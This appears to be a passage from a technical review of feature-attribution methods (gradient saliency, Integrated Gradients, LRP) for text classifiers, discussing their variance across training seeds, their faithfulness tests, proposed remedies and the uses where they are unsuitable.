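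In one clear failure, the word with the highest gradient score for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was "a", in a film-review sentence that also contained "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive". That choice did worse than all 50 random selections.

The highest win rate was 97.2%, for the same model on e-SNLI. This means the selected tokens beat 97.2% of the random selections on average, not that the explanation was right for 97.2% of the texts. The result is fairly solid, since the win rate was still 90.1% when Basu and Chakraborty filled the gaps with random tokens from other texts instead of closing them.

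The win rate of 14.8% for GPT-2 on French film reviews is much less reliable. In a check of different cut-offs, the paper reports 49.6% for what appears to be the same model, language and share of tokens. The lower figure would mean that gradient attributions are seriously misleading in this case, while the higher would mean they are no different from random. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so this case should carry little weight.

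The wording of the prompt also affects the gradient win rate, which for GPT-2 on e-SNLI was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three different prompts. GPT-2's accuracy was between 31% and 34%, about chance for three classes. An explanation of a model that cannot do the task may be faithful, but there is no reason to expect it to highlight the words relevant to the task.

The method of removing words can reverse the conclusion about an explanation. For attention weights with Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% when the researchers deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them. The gradient's win rate barely changed, from 83.7% with deletion to 83.4% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

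The paper tested IG only on BERT because it needed too much memory on the larger models. In the paper's table, IG's tokens did not significantly beat random ones for any text in the five datasets, although the paper mentions strong results for IG. Gradient saliency's tokens significantly beat random ones for 57% of full film reviews, but for no texts in the other datasets.

The 0% rates are weaker evidence against IG than they appear. With 100 random selections per text, the lowest possible p-value is $1/101$. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance when many texts are tested. If it covered all 500 texts, a p-value of $1/101$ would be significant only if at least 50 texts reached it, since $0.10 \times 50/500 = 0.01$. In that case, IG could have beaten every random selection on 49 texts, about ten times as many as expected by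 chance, and still have a rate of 0%.

The same experiments support distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. For three models on e-SNLI, the win rate had almost no correlation (below 0.04) with how well the selected tokens matched the words people marked as important.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that, for complete and linear methods such as IG, a user who tries to infer a model's behaviour from the attributions may do no better than random guessing.

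Two models with a single input are enough to see how this happens:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x).$$

The models $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 1$. Completeness therefore gives their single feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But increasing $x$ slightly above 1 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The same problem occurs in larger models because, by linearity, adding functions of other features does not change this feature's attribution.

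Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution whether a small increase would raise the output. The attribution is the same for both models, so any rule the user follows must treat them alike. If the user answers "yes" with probability $q$, the answer is right with probability $q$ for $f_1$ and $1-q$ for $f_2$, which averages to $\tfrac12$, the same as a coin toss.

Linear classifiers cannot form such pairs, because their output cannot rise and then fall along the path. For neural networks, the theorem covers several common uses of attributions: describing how a model reacts to small changes, finding features it should not rely on, and advising people on what to change to get a different decision.

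Gradient saliency is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradients are 1 and −1, which correctly distinguish the two models, although taking the L2 norm turns both into 1. Which method is misleading depends on what the user wants to know. If the input falls from 1 to 0, both outputs drop by 1, as IG correctly indicates, but the gradient of $f_2$ suggests that its output would rise.

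The theorem shows that a classifier can behave like $f_2$, but not how often trained text classifiers do. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, IG with the mask token as baseline and the logit as output ranked a single decisive token first in 80% of texts. Random order did so in about 3% of texts, though that figure comes from the LSTM. IG therefore did far better than guessing, at least for a simple rule.

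Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Someone who suspects that a film-review classifier relies on "rather" can replace the word with several natural alternatives and compare the probabilities. This takes a few forward passes, and the edited sentences can stay close to ordinary text. Testing every combination of present and missing words would take more than a million passes for a text of 20 tokens. Attributions can still help a user decide which words to test first.

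## Can the variance be reduced?

Some remedies do make explanations more alike, but there is little evidence that they make gradient saliency or IG more stable between seeds. Most of the experiments measured something else, such as the spread of accuracy or the agreement between different attribution methods. The table sorts the remedies by what they change:

| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on agreement between seeds | Main cost |
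|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Training | Gradients more alike for CNNs on two datasets | Up to 1.5 points of accuracy |
| Tying | Training | Not measured | Up to 3 points of F1 |
| SmoothGrad | Attributions | No gain with BERT-type encoders | Many gradients per text |
| Averaging over seeds | Attributions | Large in theory | Many trained models |
| Sentence scores | Unit of explanation | Higher for IG in 7 of 12 cases | Less detail |
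| AttnLRP | Attribution method | Not measured in the main experiments | A special rule for each type of layer |

### Averaging the weights during training

A network's weights keep moving from batch to batch until training stops, so the final weights depend partly on which examples came last. Stochastic weight averaging, an older technique, replaces them with an average over the later part of training. Madhyastha and Jain average from the very beginning, in a procedure they call aggressive stochastic weight averaging (ASWA):

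1. At every batch, update a running average of the weights.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step from the current weights, not from the average.
3. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), replace the current weights with the running average and continue from there.

A second version, norm-filtered ASWA, updates the average only when the weights have moved further than their average movement since the last update.

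The paper's headline figure of 72% is the average reduction in the standard deviation of the CNNs' accuracy over ten seeds, and does not measure the stability of attributions. The largest fall was on the Diabetes hospital records, from 2.26 points to 0.25. For LSTMs, the average fall was about 55%. The method needs no additional training runs, and average accuracy hardly changed in most cases, but for CNNs on Diabetes it dropped from 87.4% to 85.9%.

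Madhyastha and Jain mention one example in which the relative entropy between attention weights from different seeds fell by about 60%. For gradients, they show only plots, for CNNs on SST and Diabetes. In these plots, norm-filtered averaging made the explanations from different seeds more alike.

Part of this gain may come from making the classifiers nearly equal in accuracy. The ten original Diabetes models differed too much in accuracy to pass the equivalence test that Bogaert and colleagues use. The averaged models have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, so the best and worst of ten would typically be about 0.8 points apart. That gives $z \approx 0.9$, which would pass the test.

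Averaging also cannot remove every effect of the starting weights, although it can cancel noise from the order of the batches. In the linear model in which "deft" and "gripping" always occur together, the difference between their weights keeps its starting value throughout training, so averaging does not change it. The experiments used networks trained from scratch, so they do not show how much averaging would help a fine-tuned BERT.

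### Penalising entangled representations

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, added a penalty to the training loss to make different attribution methods agree more on the same classifier. They suspected that the encoder's output vectors for a text's tokens become too similar, with each vector describing the whole text more than its own token. This might make it harder for attribution methods to trace the evidence to individual tokens.

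They tried two penalties. Conicity is the average cosine similarity between the output vectors and their mean, so penalising it spreads the vectors apart. Tying keeps each output vector $h_i$ close to the embedding $x_i$ of its own token:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - x_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

For each trained model, they correlated the scores from IG, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based variants of both. The table shows the Pearson correlation for DistilBERT, averaged over all pairs of methods and five seeds:

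| Dataset | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Question types | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

With tying, F1 fell by at most one point for DistilBERT and three for an LSTM-based model. The improvement looks smaller under Kendall's $\tau$, which rose from 0.15 to 0.33 on SST-2. Even with the penalty, two methods put only about two thirds of token pairs in the same order.

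The experiment measures agreement between methods, which does not imply agreement between seeds. In the two-word model, gradient saliency and IG agree perfectly for any value of $a$, yet the classifiers with $a = 1.9$ and $a = 0.1$ have opposite explanations. Jukić and colleagues had five seeds for each setting, so they could have compared explanations across seeds without further training.

Agreement between methods is also a doubtful goal in itself. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, score the same units and use comparable baselines, then estimating each method's approximation error. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if the methods pass these checks. Methods that compute different quantities need not agree on a non-linear classifier, but many of them coincide on a linear one. A penalty could therefore raise agreement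 by making the classifier simpler, without making any of the methods more faithful.

Tying could even make gradient saliency less informative. If the penalty were so strong that every $h_i$ equalled $x_i$, and the classifier averaged these vectors, $J_i$ would be the same for every token. Every token would then have the same gradient, and the L2 norm would give them all the same score. Jukić and colleagues stayed far from this extreme because they accepted only penalties that lowered F1 on the validation data by at most three points. Anyone who uses tying to stabilise gradient saliency should still run the random-head test.

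One of their findings fits the idea that redundant evidence causes disagreement. Without a penalty, the methods agreed less on easy texts, which the model had classified correctly in all five epochs (0.24 to 0.34), than on those it had classified correctly in only two or three (0.36 to 0.50). Jukić and colleagues suspect that the easy texts contain so much evidence for the label that small changes barely affect the prediction. Tying raised agreement on the easy texts to between 0.48 and 0.57.

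### Smoothing the gradients of one model

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a text, which removes variation over short distances in the embedding space. The two-word model with $a = 1$ and the added wave $0.001\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ is an ideal case. Its gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(2, 0)$, although its score is almost exactly $x_1 + x_2$. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each input multiplies the wave's contribution to the expected gradient by $e^{-9}$, so SmoothGrad gives almost exactly $(1, 1)$.

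SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby points, which changes nothing for the models with $a = 1.9$ and $a = 0.1$ because each model's gradient is the same at every point. This is consistent with the first experiments of Zafar and colleagues, in which SmoothGrad did not improve stability between seeds. SmoothGrad also needs one gradient computation for each noisy copy of the input.

### Averaging the attributions of many models

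A more direct remedy is to train several models with different seeds and average their attributions. Using the signal and noise that Bogaert and colleagues define, suppose that the mean scores of the words have a variance of 1 and that a typical word's score has a variance of 4 between seeds. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single explanation is then $1/4 = 0.25$. Averaging $m$ independent models divides the noise by $m$:

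$$\mathrm{SNR}_m = \frac{1}{4/m} = \frac{m}{4}.$$

Raising the ratio from 0.25 to 4 therefore takes an average over 16 models. The expected correlation is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ between two single explanations and $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$ between two separate averages of 16.

The cost depends heavily on the text. If all pairs of models have the same correlation $\rho$, the averages of two separate groups of $m$ models have a correlation of

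$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In the CamemBERT experiment, LRP explanations had correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 for the two news texts. Raising these to 0.8 would take 23 and 6 models per group, respectively. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the models are independent draws from one training procedure. If all the models start from the same pretrained encoder, averaging cannot cancel whatever that encoder contributes to every explanation.

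The main objection to averaging is that the result describes a training procedure rather than any single deployed model. Averaging the two-word models gives $(1, 1)$, which suggests that "gripping" contributes half of the score. But if the deployed model has $a = 1.9$, removing "gripping" lowers its score only from 2 to 1.9. The stable average is therefore a worse explanation than the unstable individual one for a user who wants to know why this classifier made this decision. It is the right quantity for a researcher studying what a kind of model tends to learn from a dataset, provided the explanations do not fall into separate groups.

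One way around the objection is to deploy all the models together and average their scores. Gradients and IG are linear in the model, so with a common baseline input,

$$\mathrm{IG}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s} f_s\Big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\mathrm{IG}(f_s).$$

The averaged attributions are then exactly those of the function that makes the decision, but each prediction takes $m$ times as much compute. The equation does not hold for scores that use the L2 norm. If a token's gradient is $(1,0)$ in one model and $(-1,0)$ in the other, the average of the two norms is 1, but the combined model's gradient for that token is zero. The gradient vectors have to be averaged before the norm is taken.

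### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Attributions from different seeds may differ for the words in a sentence but agree for the sentence as a whole. If "deft" and "gripping" are in the same sentence, IG gives that sentence a score of 2 for every value of $a$, because the two attributions always sum to 2. If they are in different sentences, the disagreement remains. In a text of only one sentence, such as the one about the "deftly wrought suspense yarn", agreement is perfect, but the explanation gives no information about which part of the text mattered.

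In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues calculated IG's sentence scores by adding up the scores of the tokens in each sentence. Compared with token scores, the median overlap between seeds rose in seven of the 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, by up to 23 points, and fell in four. (The paper counts eight increases, but one of the differences in its table is zero.)

However, the overlap with a random-head classifier also rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. With DistilBERT on medical abstracts, sentence scores raised the overlap between the two trained classifiers by 23 points and the overlap with the random head by 39 points. At least part of IG's greater stability therefore came with less dependence on what the head had learned.

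Sentence scores worked better with SHAP, where Zafar and colleagues hid whole sentences instead of adding up token scores. The overlap between seeds rose in eight of the 12 combinations, and the overlap with the random head fell in ten. All four decreases in overlap between seeds were on the Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, compared with ten for the film reviews and eight for the abstracts. The medians also exaggerate differences for short texts, because the top quarter of eight sentences is two sentences, so the Jaccard overlap can only be 0, $\tfrac13$ or 1.

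Hiding whole sentences also made repeated SHAP runs on the same model agree much more. A ten-sentence text has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets of sentences, so the 2,068 altered texts that the settings allow are enough to try them all. Gradient saliency and IG would not benefit, since they involve no sampling.

Because sentences are coarser units than tokens, the deletion test has to remove more text when it uses them. When Zafar and colleagues removed tokens from film reviews in order of their IG scores, they had to remove 39% of the text before BERT's label changed. When they removed sentences, they had to remove 78%. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words.

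The paper also reports an experiment with people, who had to label texts with up to 10% of the words highlighted. The table shows how often they chose the correct label:

| Highlighting | Film reviews | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 62% |
| Tokens | 80% | 61% |
| Sentences | 84% | 65% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more helpful than tokens. Their tests do not support this for accuracy, because the p-values of 0.03 and 0.10 were both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each participant labelled 50 texts, so the 2,150 answers about film reviews come from only about 43 people, and treating them as independent probably makes the p-values too low. On film reviews, people did best with no highlighting. The experiment measures how much the highlights help people find the true label, which is different from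 how faithful the highlights are to the classifier.

### Switching to another attribution method

KernelSHAP depends more on the trained head than gradient saliency does, but it is no more stable between seeds. ALTI is more stable but does not use the head. Most newer alternatives have been tested for faithfulness.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapted LRP to the attention layers of transformers. The older rules fit linear layers well, but attention also multiplies variable quantities by each other and applies a softmax. AttnLRP divides the score of a product equally between its two factors and replaces the softmax with a linear approximation at the current input. In normalisation layers, it passes the score through the normalising step unchanged. The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, whereas hiding each token in turn requires one forward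 pass per token.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers replaced tokens in order from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and calculated the area between the two curves. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters on film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, IG 1.23, SmoothGrad 0.25 and gradient times input 0.12, while random scores gave −0.01. These results are for one trained copy of the model, so they do not show whether AttnLRP would be more stable between seeds.

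AttnLRP also lacks implementation invariance. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, which equals 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting the score equally at each multiplication gives $x_3$ 12 and the other two inputs 6 each. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. They also built two image classifiers with the same weights that multiplied their matrices in different orders. The correlation between the two classifiers' attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for IG.

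This flaw alone should not make explanations differ between seeds, because two fine-tuned copies of BERT multiply in the same order. It could affect comparisons between different architectures or software implementations.

You and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and compared each method with leave-one-out scores, the change in the logit when one token is masked. They included CP-LRP, a variant that treats the attention weights as constants. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of this approach applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected ones. The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out:

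| Method | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb (full film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

IG does very badly here, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Leave-one-out misses redundant words, as in the saturated toy classifier, where IG gives the more sensible answer. You et al. also rescaled each explanation so that its scores sum to one. If IG's attributions for a text have a negative sum, dividing by it reverses every sign, which also reverses the sign of the correlation. This may have pulled IG's average towards zero.

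Which of the two LRP variants does better also depends on the test, since AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by 2.50 to 1.72 on LLaMA 2. Both Sanyal and Ren, and Enguehard, also evaluated their modified IG paths by removing words, which measures faithfulness, not stability between seeds.

The choice of LRP rules could still affect stability. Achtibat and colleagues left the version by Chefer and colleagues out of their comparison because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests. Bogaert and colleagues used that version to explain their CamemBERT models, so some of the variation they found may come from the attribution method rather than the classifiers. Explaining the same 100 models again with AttnLRP, gradient saliency and IG would show how much, and require no new training.

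## When are these methods unsuitable as explanations?

Researchers disagree about whether variance between seeds counts against an explanation. Bogaert and colleagues argue that it can, and give the example of a person on trial before an automated judge. Suppose the system could give many reasons for its judgment that look very different to a human reader, but nothing in the algorithm favors one over another. Presenting just one would then be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded convincing. Zafar and colleagues start from a similar position, since they expect classifiers with almost the same predictions to have almost the same attributions.

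Bogaert and colleagues attribute the opposing view, that different algorithms can reach the same answer, to *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2022), a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch. If two classifiers reach a label in different ways, a faithful method should give them different attributions, and identical ones would be wrong for at least one of them.

Both arguments hold in the two-word model with "deft" and "gripping". IG describes each classifier correctly, but the seed determines which word the user sees at the top. The litigant argument is therefore an objection to presenting one classifier's attribution as the only reason for a label, but not to using it to describe that classifier.

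Bogaert and colleagues accept that explanations can differ, but ask that their distribution be clearly different from one in which every possible explanation is equally likely. A few groups of similar explanations would trouble them less, because each group could correspond to a reasonable reading of the law. In their later comparison with human readers, they looked for such groups among CamemBERT explanations using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. They saw no clear groups, although a two-dimensional plot of 100 explanations could easily miss some.

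### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A similar dispute arose over attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights of trained LSTM classifiers with almost no effect on the predictions, and concluded that attention is not a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

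Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds and used the differences between their attention weights as a baseline for normal variation. On film-review sentences, the weights hardly changed between seeds. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, they changed so much that the altered weights of Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable. This baseline cannot show whether explanations within the normal range are faithful.

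Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models to imitate an ordinary model's predictions while using very different attention weights. On full film reviews, one of these models had an F1 of 0.905, practically the same as the ordinary model's 0.902. They then inserted each model's attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the ordinary model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights.

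An outside test can therefore distinguish between two sets of weights when accuracy cannot. But the test measures how informative the weights are about the task. The altered weights may still be faithful to the model that produced them, because that model used them to compute its output.

For gradient saliency and IG, a more direct test would check whether the differences between two classifiers' attributions match differences in how the classifiers behave. Let $a_i$ be the IG attribution of token $i$ and $e_i$ the drop in the score when a neutral word replaces that token. For classifiers $A$ and $B$, compute

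$$\Delta a_i = a_i^A - a_i^B, \qquad \Delta e_i = e_i^A - e_i^B, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i \Delta a_i\, \Delta e_i}{\sum_i (\Delta a_i)^2}.$$

A slope $\beta$ near 1 means that the classifiers react differently to the words on which their attributions differ, while a slope near 0 means that the attributions differ without any matching difference in behaviour.

In the two-word model, the attributions for $a = 1.9$ and $a = 0.1$ differ by $(1.8, -1.8)$, and so do the effects of removing each word, which gives $\beta = 1$. This pair supports the view that attributions should differ. The scores $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 0.001\sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$ have IG attributions of $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, but removing either word lowers both scores by about 1. Here $\beta$ is below 0.001, and the explanations are arbitrary.

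This slope does not suit gradient saliency, because the L2 norm of a gradient is not measured in units of the output. A simpler test is whether replacing each classifier's own top words changes its output more than replacing the other classifier's top words. Both tests should also replace pairs of words, because replacing one of several redundant words may have no effect. The published experiments seem to measure both agreement between seeds and the effect of removing words, but not whether the two are related.

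Bogaert and colleagues suspect that scores for single tokens are too simple a format for a large model. As a different test, they suggest checking whether a smaller model has more stable explanations. The result would be useful, but it could not settle the dispute. A smaller model might have more stable explanations because the format suits it better, or because its training leads to more similar functions.

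### Do people agree more than classifiers do?

People also give different reasons for the same judgment, so some variation between classifiers might be acceptable. Bogaert and colleagues compared 100 CamemBERT models, fine-tuned with different seeds, with 41 or 42 French-speaking readers on ten short newspaper excerpts, five news and five opinion. The readers labelled each excerpt and highlighted the words that had led them to the label, using three colours to show degrees of importance. The study used LRP to explain the models, so its results do not directly concern gradient saliency or IG.

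For both groups, the researchers correlated each explanation with the mean of the others, once for the most important token and once for all tokens. The readers agreed with each other more than the models did on the most important token, but less over all tokens. The readers were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces. The models were more consistent on news, but only when the comparison included all tokens.

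The researchers plot the models' agreement against the number of top tokens for four of the texts. Agreement levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for the news texts and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the opinion texts. If all pairs of models agree equally, the correlation between two individual models is about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and only 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion.

The readers' advantage on the top token comes partly from the format. A reader can mark a whole phrase in the strongest colour, whereas LRP gives almost every token a different score. When the researchers sorted the LRP scores into four levels, the same models agreed more on the top token and less over all tokens. The researchers warn that tied scores can raise such correlations.

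The choice of texts also favours the readers. The ten excerpts come from 16 that the first 26 participants, all journalism students, had labelled unanimously. The excerpts were not selected for agreement among the models, 57 of which wrongly labelled one opinion piece "news".

The explanations of that opinion piece don't clearly support the view that explanations should differ when classifiers do, because they weren't all about the same score. The 43 models that chose "opinion" were explained using their "opinion" score, and the word most often ranked first was "raison", from an expression meaning "to be right to". The human readers also considered it the most important word. Explanations for the models that chose "news" were about the "news" score and favoured "autorise" ("authorises"), the main verb of the only quoted sentence. The two groups' top words hardly overlapped, but the two scores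 could highlight different words even within a single model. Explaining both scores for every model would separate the effect of the score from that of the model.

The 100 models may differ in how they reach their predictions, so their LRP explanations could differ and still all be correct. That would require LRP to be faithful to each model, which the study assumes without testing.

### Claims about the task or the data

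Gradient saliency and IG describe one trained classifier, so a single set of attributions cannot support a claim about the task or the data. If "Thursday" gets a high attribution in a news classifier, it does not follow that weekdays distinguish news from opinion, since a classifier trained with another seed might rely on quotation marks. A word can also rank highly because of a peculiarity of the dataset. Bogaert and colleagues suspect this of "parking", a top-50 word for news, and "flamandes" ("Flemish"), a top-50 word for opinion.

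Such a reading can be badly wrong, as a case from marine biology shows. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) trained networks to recognise heat stress in corals from 90,579 measurements of genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes. There were only 13 samples, six of them from heated tanks. Gradient saliency selected the 1,300 measurements used to train the final model.

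Victor repeated the selection with different seeds and measured the overlap on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is identical selection. For the four types of measurement, the overlap was between 0.00 and 0.06. With the same starting weights but different training samples, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.30. The starting weights therefore had more influence on the selection than the choice of corals did.

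The predictions gave no warning of this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.927 with the measurements that saliency had selected, and 0.936 with the same number chosen at random. An earlier version of the preprint had interpreted the saliency scores as a hierarchy in which proteins mattered more than gene activity. Victor now states that the hierarchy is not evidence about biology and that the selected measurements cannot serve as biomarkers. (The preprint's other withdrawn claims fell because of a separate error in how it evaluated the models.)

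The coral networks are an extreme case. They started from random weights and had taken only 20 small training steps before the selection, whereas text classifiers usually start from a pretrained encoder, and their top tokens overlap well above chance. Victor also computed the gradients of each network's internal output vector, so the final classification layers did not directly influence the scores. The study is a single-author preprint with one tiny dataset. But researchers in any field can use its control experiment to check that a list of selected features is more consistent and more useful than a random list before they interpret it.

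### Decisions about a person

People affected by a decision are usually owed a reason that does not depend on chance. If a developer could have deployed any of 100 equally accurate classifiers trained with different random seeds, the seed may determine whether a rejected applicant is told that the problem was their work history or their address. The attribution may describe the deployed classifier correctly, but it cannot justify the decision, because an equally accurate classifier might have highlighted something else.

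Seed variance also lets a developer choose a convenient explanation. Suppose an embarrassing word is among the top tokens for 95% of seeds. A developer who trains 20 classifiers has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$ of getting at least one that does not highlight it, and with 59 classifiers the chance is 95%. In the CamemBERT experiments of Bogaert and colleagues, each classifier trained for two epochs of about four minutes each, so training 59 would take less than eight hours. The applicant would see one ordinary-looking explanation and could not know about the others.

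Saving the model and its settings before any decision removes this freedom, but it doesn't supply a justification. If the applicant wants to know what would have changed the outcome, running the classifier on altered versions of the application is better. If the decision needs a stable and complete account of its reasons, a simpler model may be better.

However, the simpler model was less accurate on articles from a newspaper that had supplied no training data. Bogaert and colleagues' logistic regression reached 76.8% accuracy, or 80.6% with nine additional linguistic features, while the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5%. In a court or a benefits office, ten more errors per hundred cases could do more harm than an unstable explanation.

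### Models that will be retrained

Attributions go out of date when a developer retrains the classifier, even on the same data. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, about three in ten of the tokens highlighted by IG changed on average. Documentation listing the words a classifier "uses" should therefore apply only to the saved version used to produce the list.

Retraining also complicates before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a developer finds that "gay" is among a toxicity classifier's top tokens in harmless comments, adds corrective training examples, and retrains, after which the word is no longer a top token. If it would have dropped out in 30% of retrainings without the new examples, one retraining is weak evidence that they worked. If it drops out in all of five retrainings with different seeds, chance is a poor explanation, since that would happen only about 0.2% of the time without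 the new examples ($0.3^5$). Wiegreffe and Pinter used seed variance as a baseline in the same way for attention.

Even then, the developer would have shown only that the highlights changed. The developer needs to know whether the classifier still labels harmless comments as toxic because of the word, and can test this directly by swapping the word in test comments.

Madsen and colleagues point out that instability also affects anything based on an explanation, such as edits to the model or advice about how to get a different outcome. They propose training every version of a model with the same human-readable concepts and the same way of representing a missing token. This would make explanations of different versions easier to compare, but not necessarily identical, because each training run still produces different weights.

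### Texts with redundant evidence

When several words each suffice for a label, a word can be important despite a low attribution. In the two-word model with $a = 1.9$, "gripping" alone is enough for a positive label, but someone who reads the attribution as a list of the words required for the label would wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use it.

This matters most in audits that look for evidence a classifier should not use. An application might reveal the applicant's origin through a place name, a school and a language. If most of the score goes to the school under one seed, the place name can rank near the bottom even though it would produce the same decision on its own. Deleting the school from the data would then not stop the classifier from using the applicant's origin.

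A quick check is to replace the top-ranked word with a neutral one. If the label and its probability barely change, the text may contain redundant evidence, or the attribution may be wrong. Replacing groups of related words can distinguish the two. If replacing the words together lowers the score much more than replacing them separately, that is a sign of redundancy. Without that check, the attributions should not be used to claim that a word has no influence.

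### Settings chosen after seeing the results

An analyst can produce an IG explanation in many ways. Two output targets, five common baseline inputs and two reductions make 20 combinations, and the analyst also chooses the number of steps and how many tokens to highlight. An analyst who tries several combinations and presents the one that looks most sensible is selecting for plausibility.

Suppose a word is irrelevant and each combination of settings has a 25% probability of placing it in the top quarter of tokens. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one of five combinations places it there would be $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$. In practice the results are correlated, so the probability is lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen explanation cannot tell how many combinations were tried.

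How scores are combined or displayed is also a setting. In their comparison with human readers, Bogaert and colleagues combined all 100 models' explanations of one news text in two ways. The word "phénomène" ("phenomenon") did not stand out when they averaged all the scores, but it did when they counted only each model's top word. Both displays accurately summarized the same LRP scores.

Choosing the settings in advance prevents the analyst from adjusting the method until its results fit a theory, but it does not make the settings correct. If there is no good reason to prefer one baseline, the analyst should report results for several and treat words that appear important under only one of them as uncertain.

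### Models without a known-answer test

A method's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. In the planted-shortcut tests, gradient saliency with the L2 norm found nearly all the decisive tokens on BERT but only about half to three quarters of them on an LSTM. Without such a test on the same kind of model and task, a user cannot know whether the highlighted words are better than randomly chosen ones.

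In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) survey methods for explaining individual outputs. They describe gradient-based attribution neutrally, as a way to reveal the importance of inputs through partial derivatives, and say that one must define those derivatives precisely. Their warnings about unfaithful explanations concern the reasons and reasoning steps that language models write.

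The survey's examples don't support the view that gradients are the safer choice. All five of its representative studies of feature attribution used BERT or closely related models, while those on written explanations used much larger models such as GPT-3.5. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, gradient attributions did worse than random selection in half of the combinations of model and English dataset.

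Madsen and colleagues are much more critical. They call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of a specified change to the input within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Ordinary training does not guarantee that gradients meet either condition. The two conditions are useful for judging any method, including their own. They imply that a gradient attribution for a large language model needs its own test on that model and prompt.

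### Uses that remain defensible

Attributions are useful for deciding what to test in one fixed classifier. The "deftly wrought suspense yarn" sentence is an example: one of the two film-review classifiers highlighted "rather" in the phrase "coloring rather than substance". Two edits would test different ideas about why:

- "coloring instead of substance" keeps the meaning but removes the word. If the probability changes a lot, the classifier depends on the word itself.
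- "coloring and substance" removes the reservation. If only this edit changes the probability, the classifier probably responds to the meaning of the phrase.

If neither edit has much effect, either the highlighted words matter little to the prediction or the sentence contains other sufficient evidence. In each case the conclusion comes from the edits, so an unstable attribution wastes some time but does not lead to a false claim. Replacing a few randomly chosen words in the same way gives a baseline for how much any edit changes the probability.

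The first condition of Madsen and colleagues makes this check more precise. For gradient saliency, the linear approximation predicts that replacing the embedding $x_i$ with $\tilde x_i$ changes the score by $g_i \cdot (\tilde x_i - x_i)$. With $\Delta f$ as the observed change and $\xi$ as the tolerance, the attribution passes if

$$\big|\Delta f - g_i \cdot (\tilde x_i - x_i)\big| \le \xi.$$

For example, if the gradient predicts a drop of 0.30 but the score falls by 0.05, the error is 0.25, and the attribution fails at a tolerance of 0.10. Passing the test supports the attribution only for similar edits. The test needs the full gradient vector because the L2 norm alone does not predict the direction or size of a change.

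Attributions from several models can also suggest hypotheses about a task, provided other data confirm them. Bogaert and colleagues did this with ten CamemBERT models:

1. They averaged each word's LRP score over the 1,000 test articles, separately for each model.
2. They kept words that were among the top 100 for at least five of the ten models.
3. They looked for patterns in the 50 highest-scoring words for each class, such as reporting verbs in news and discourse markers in opinion pieces.
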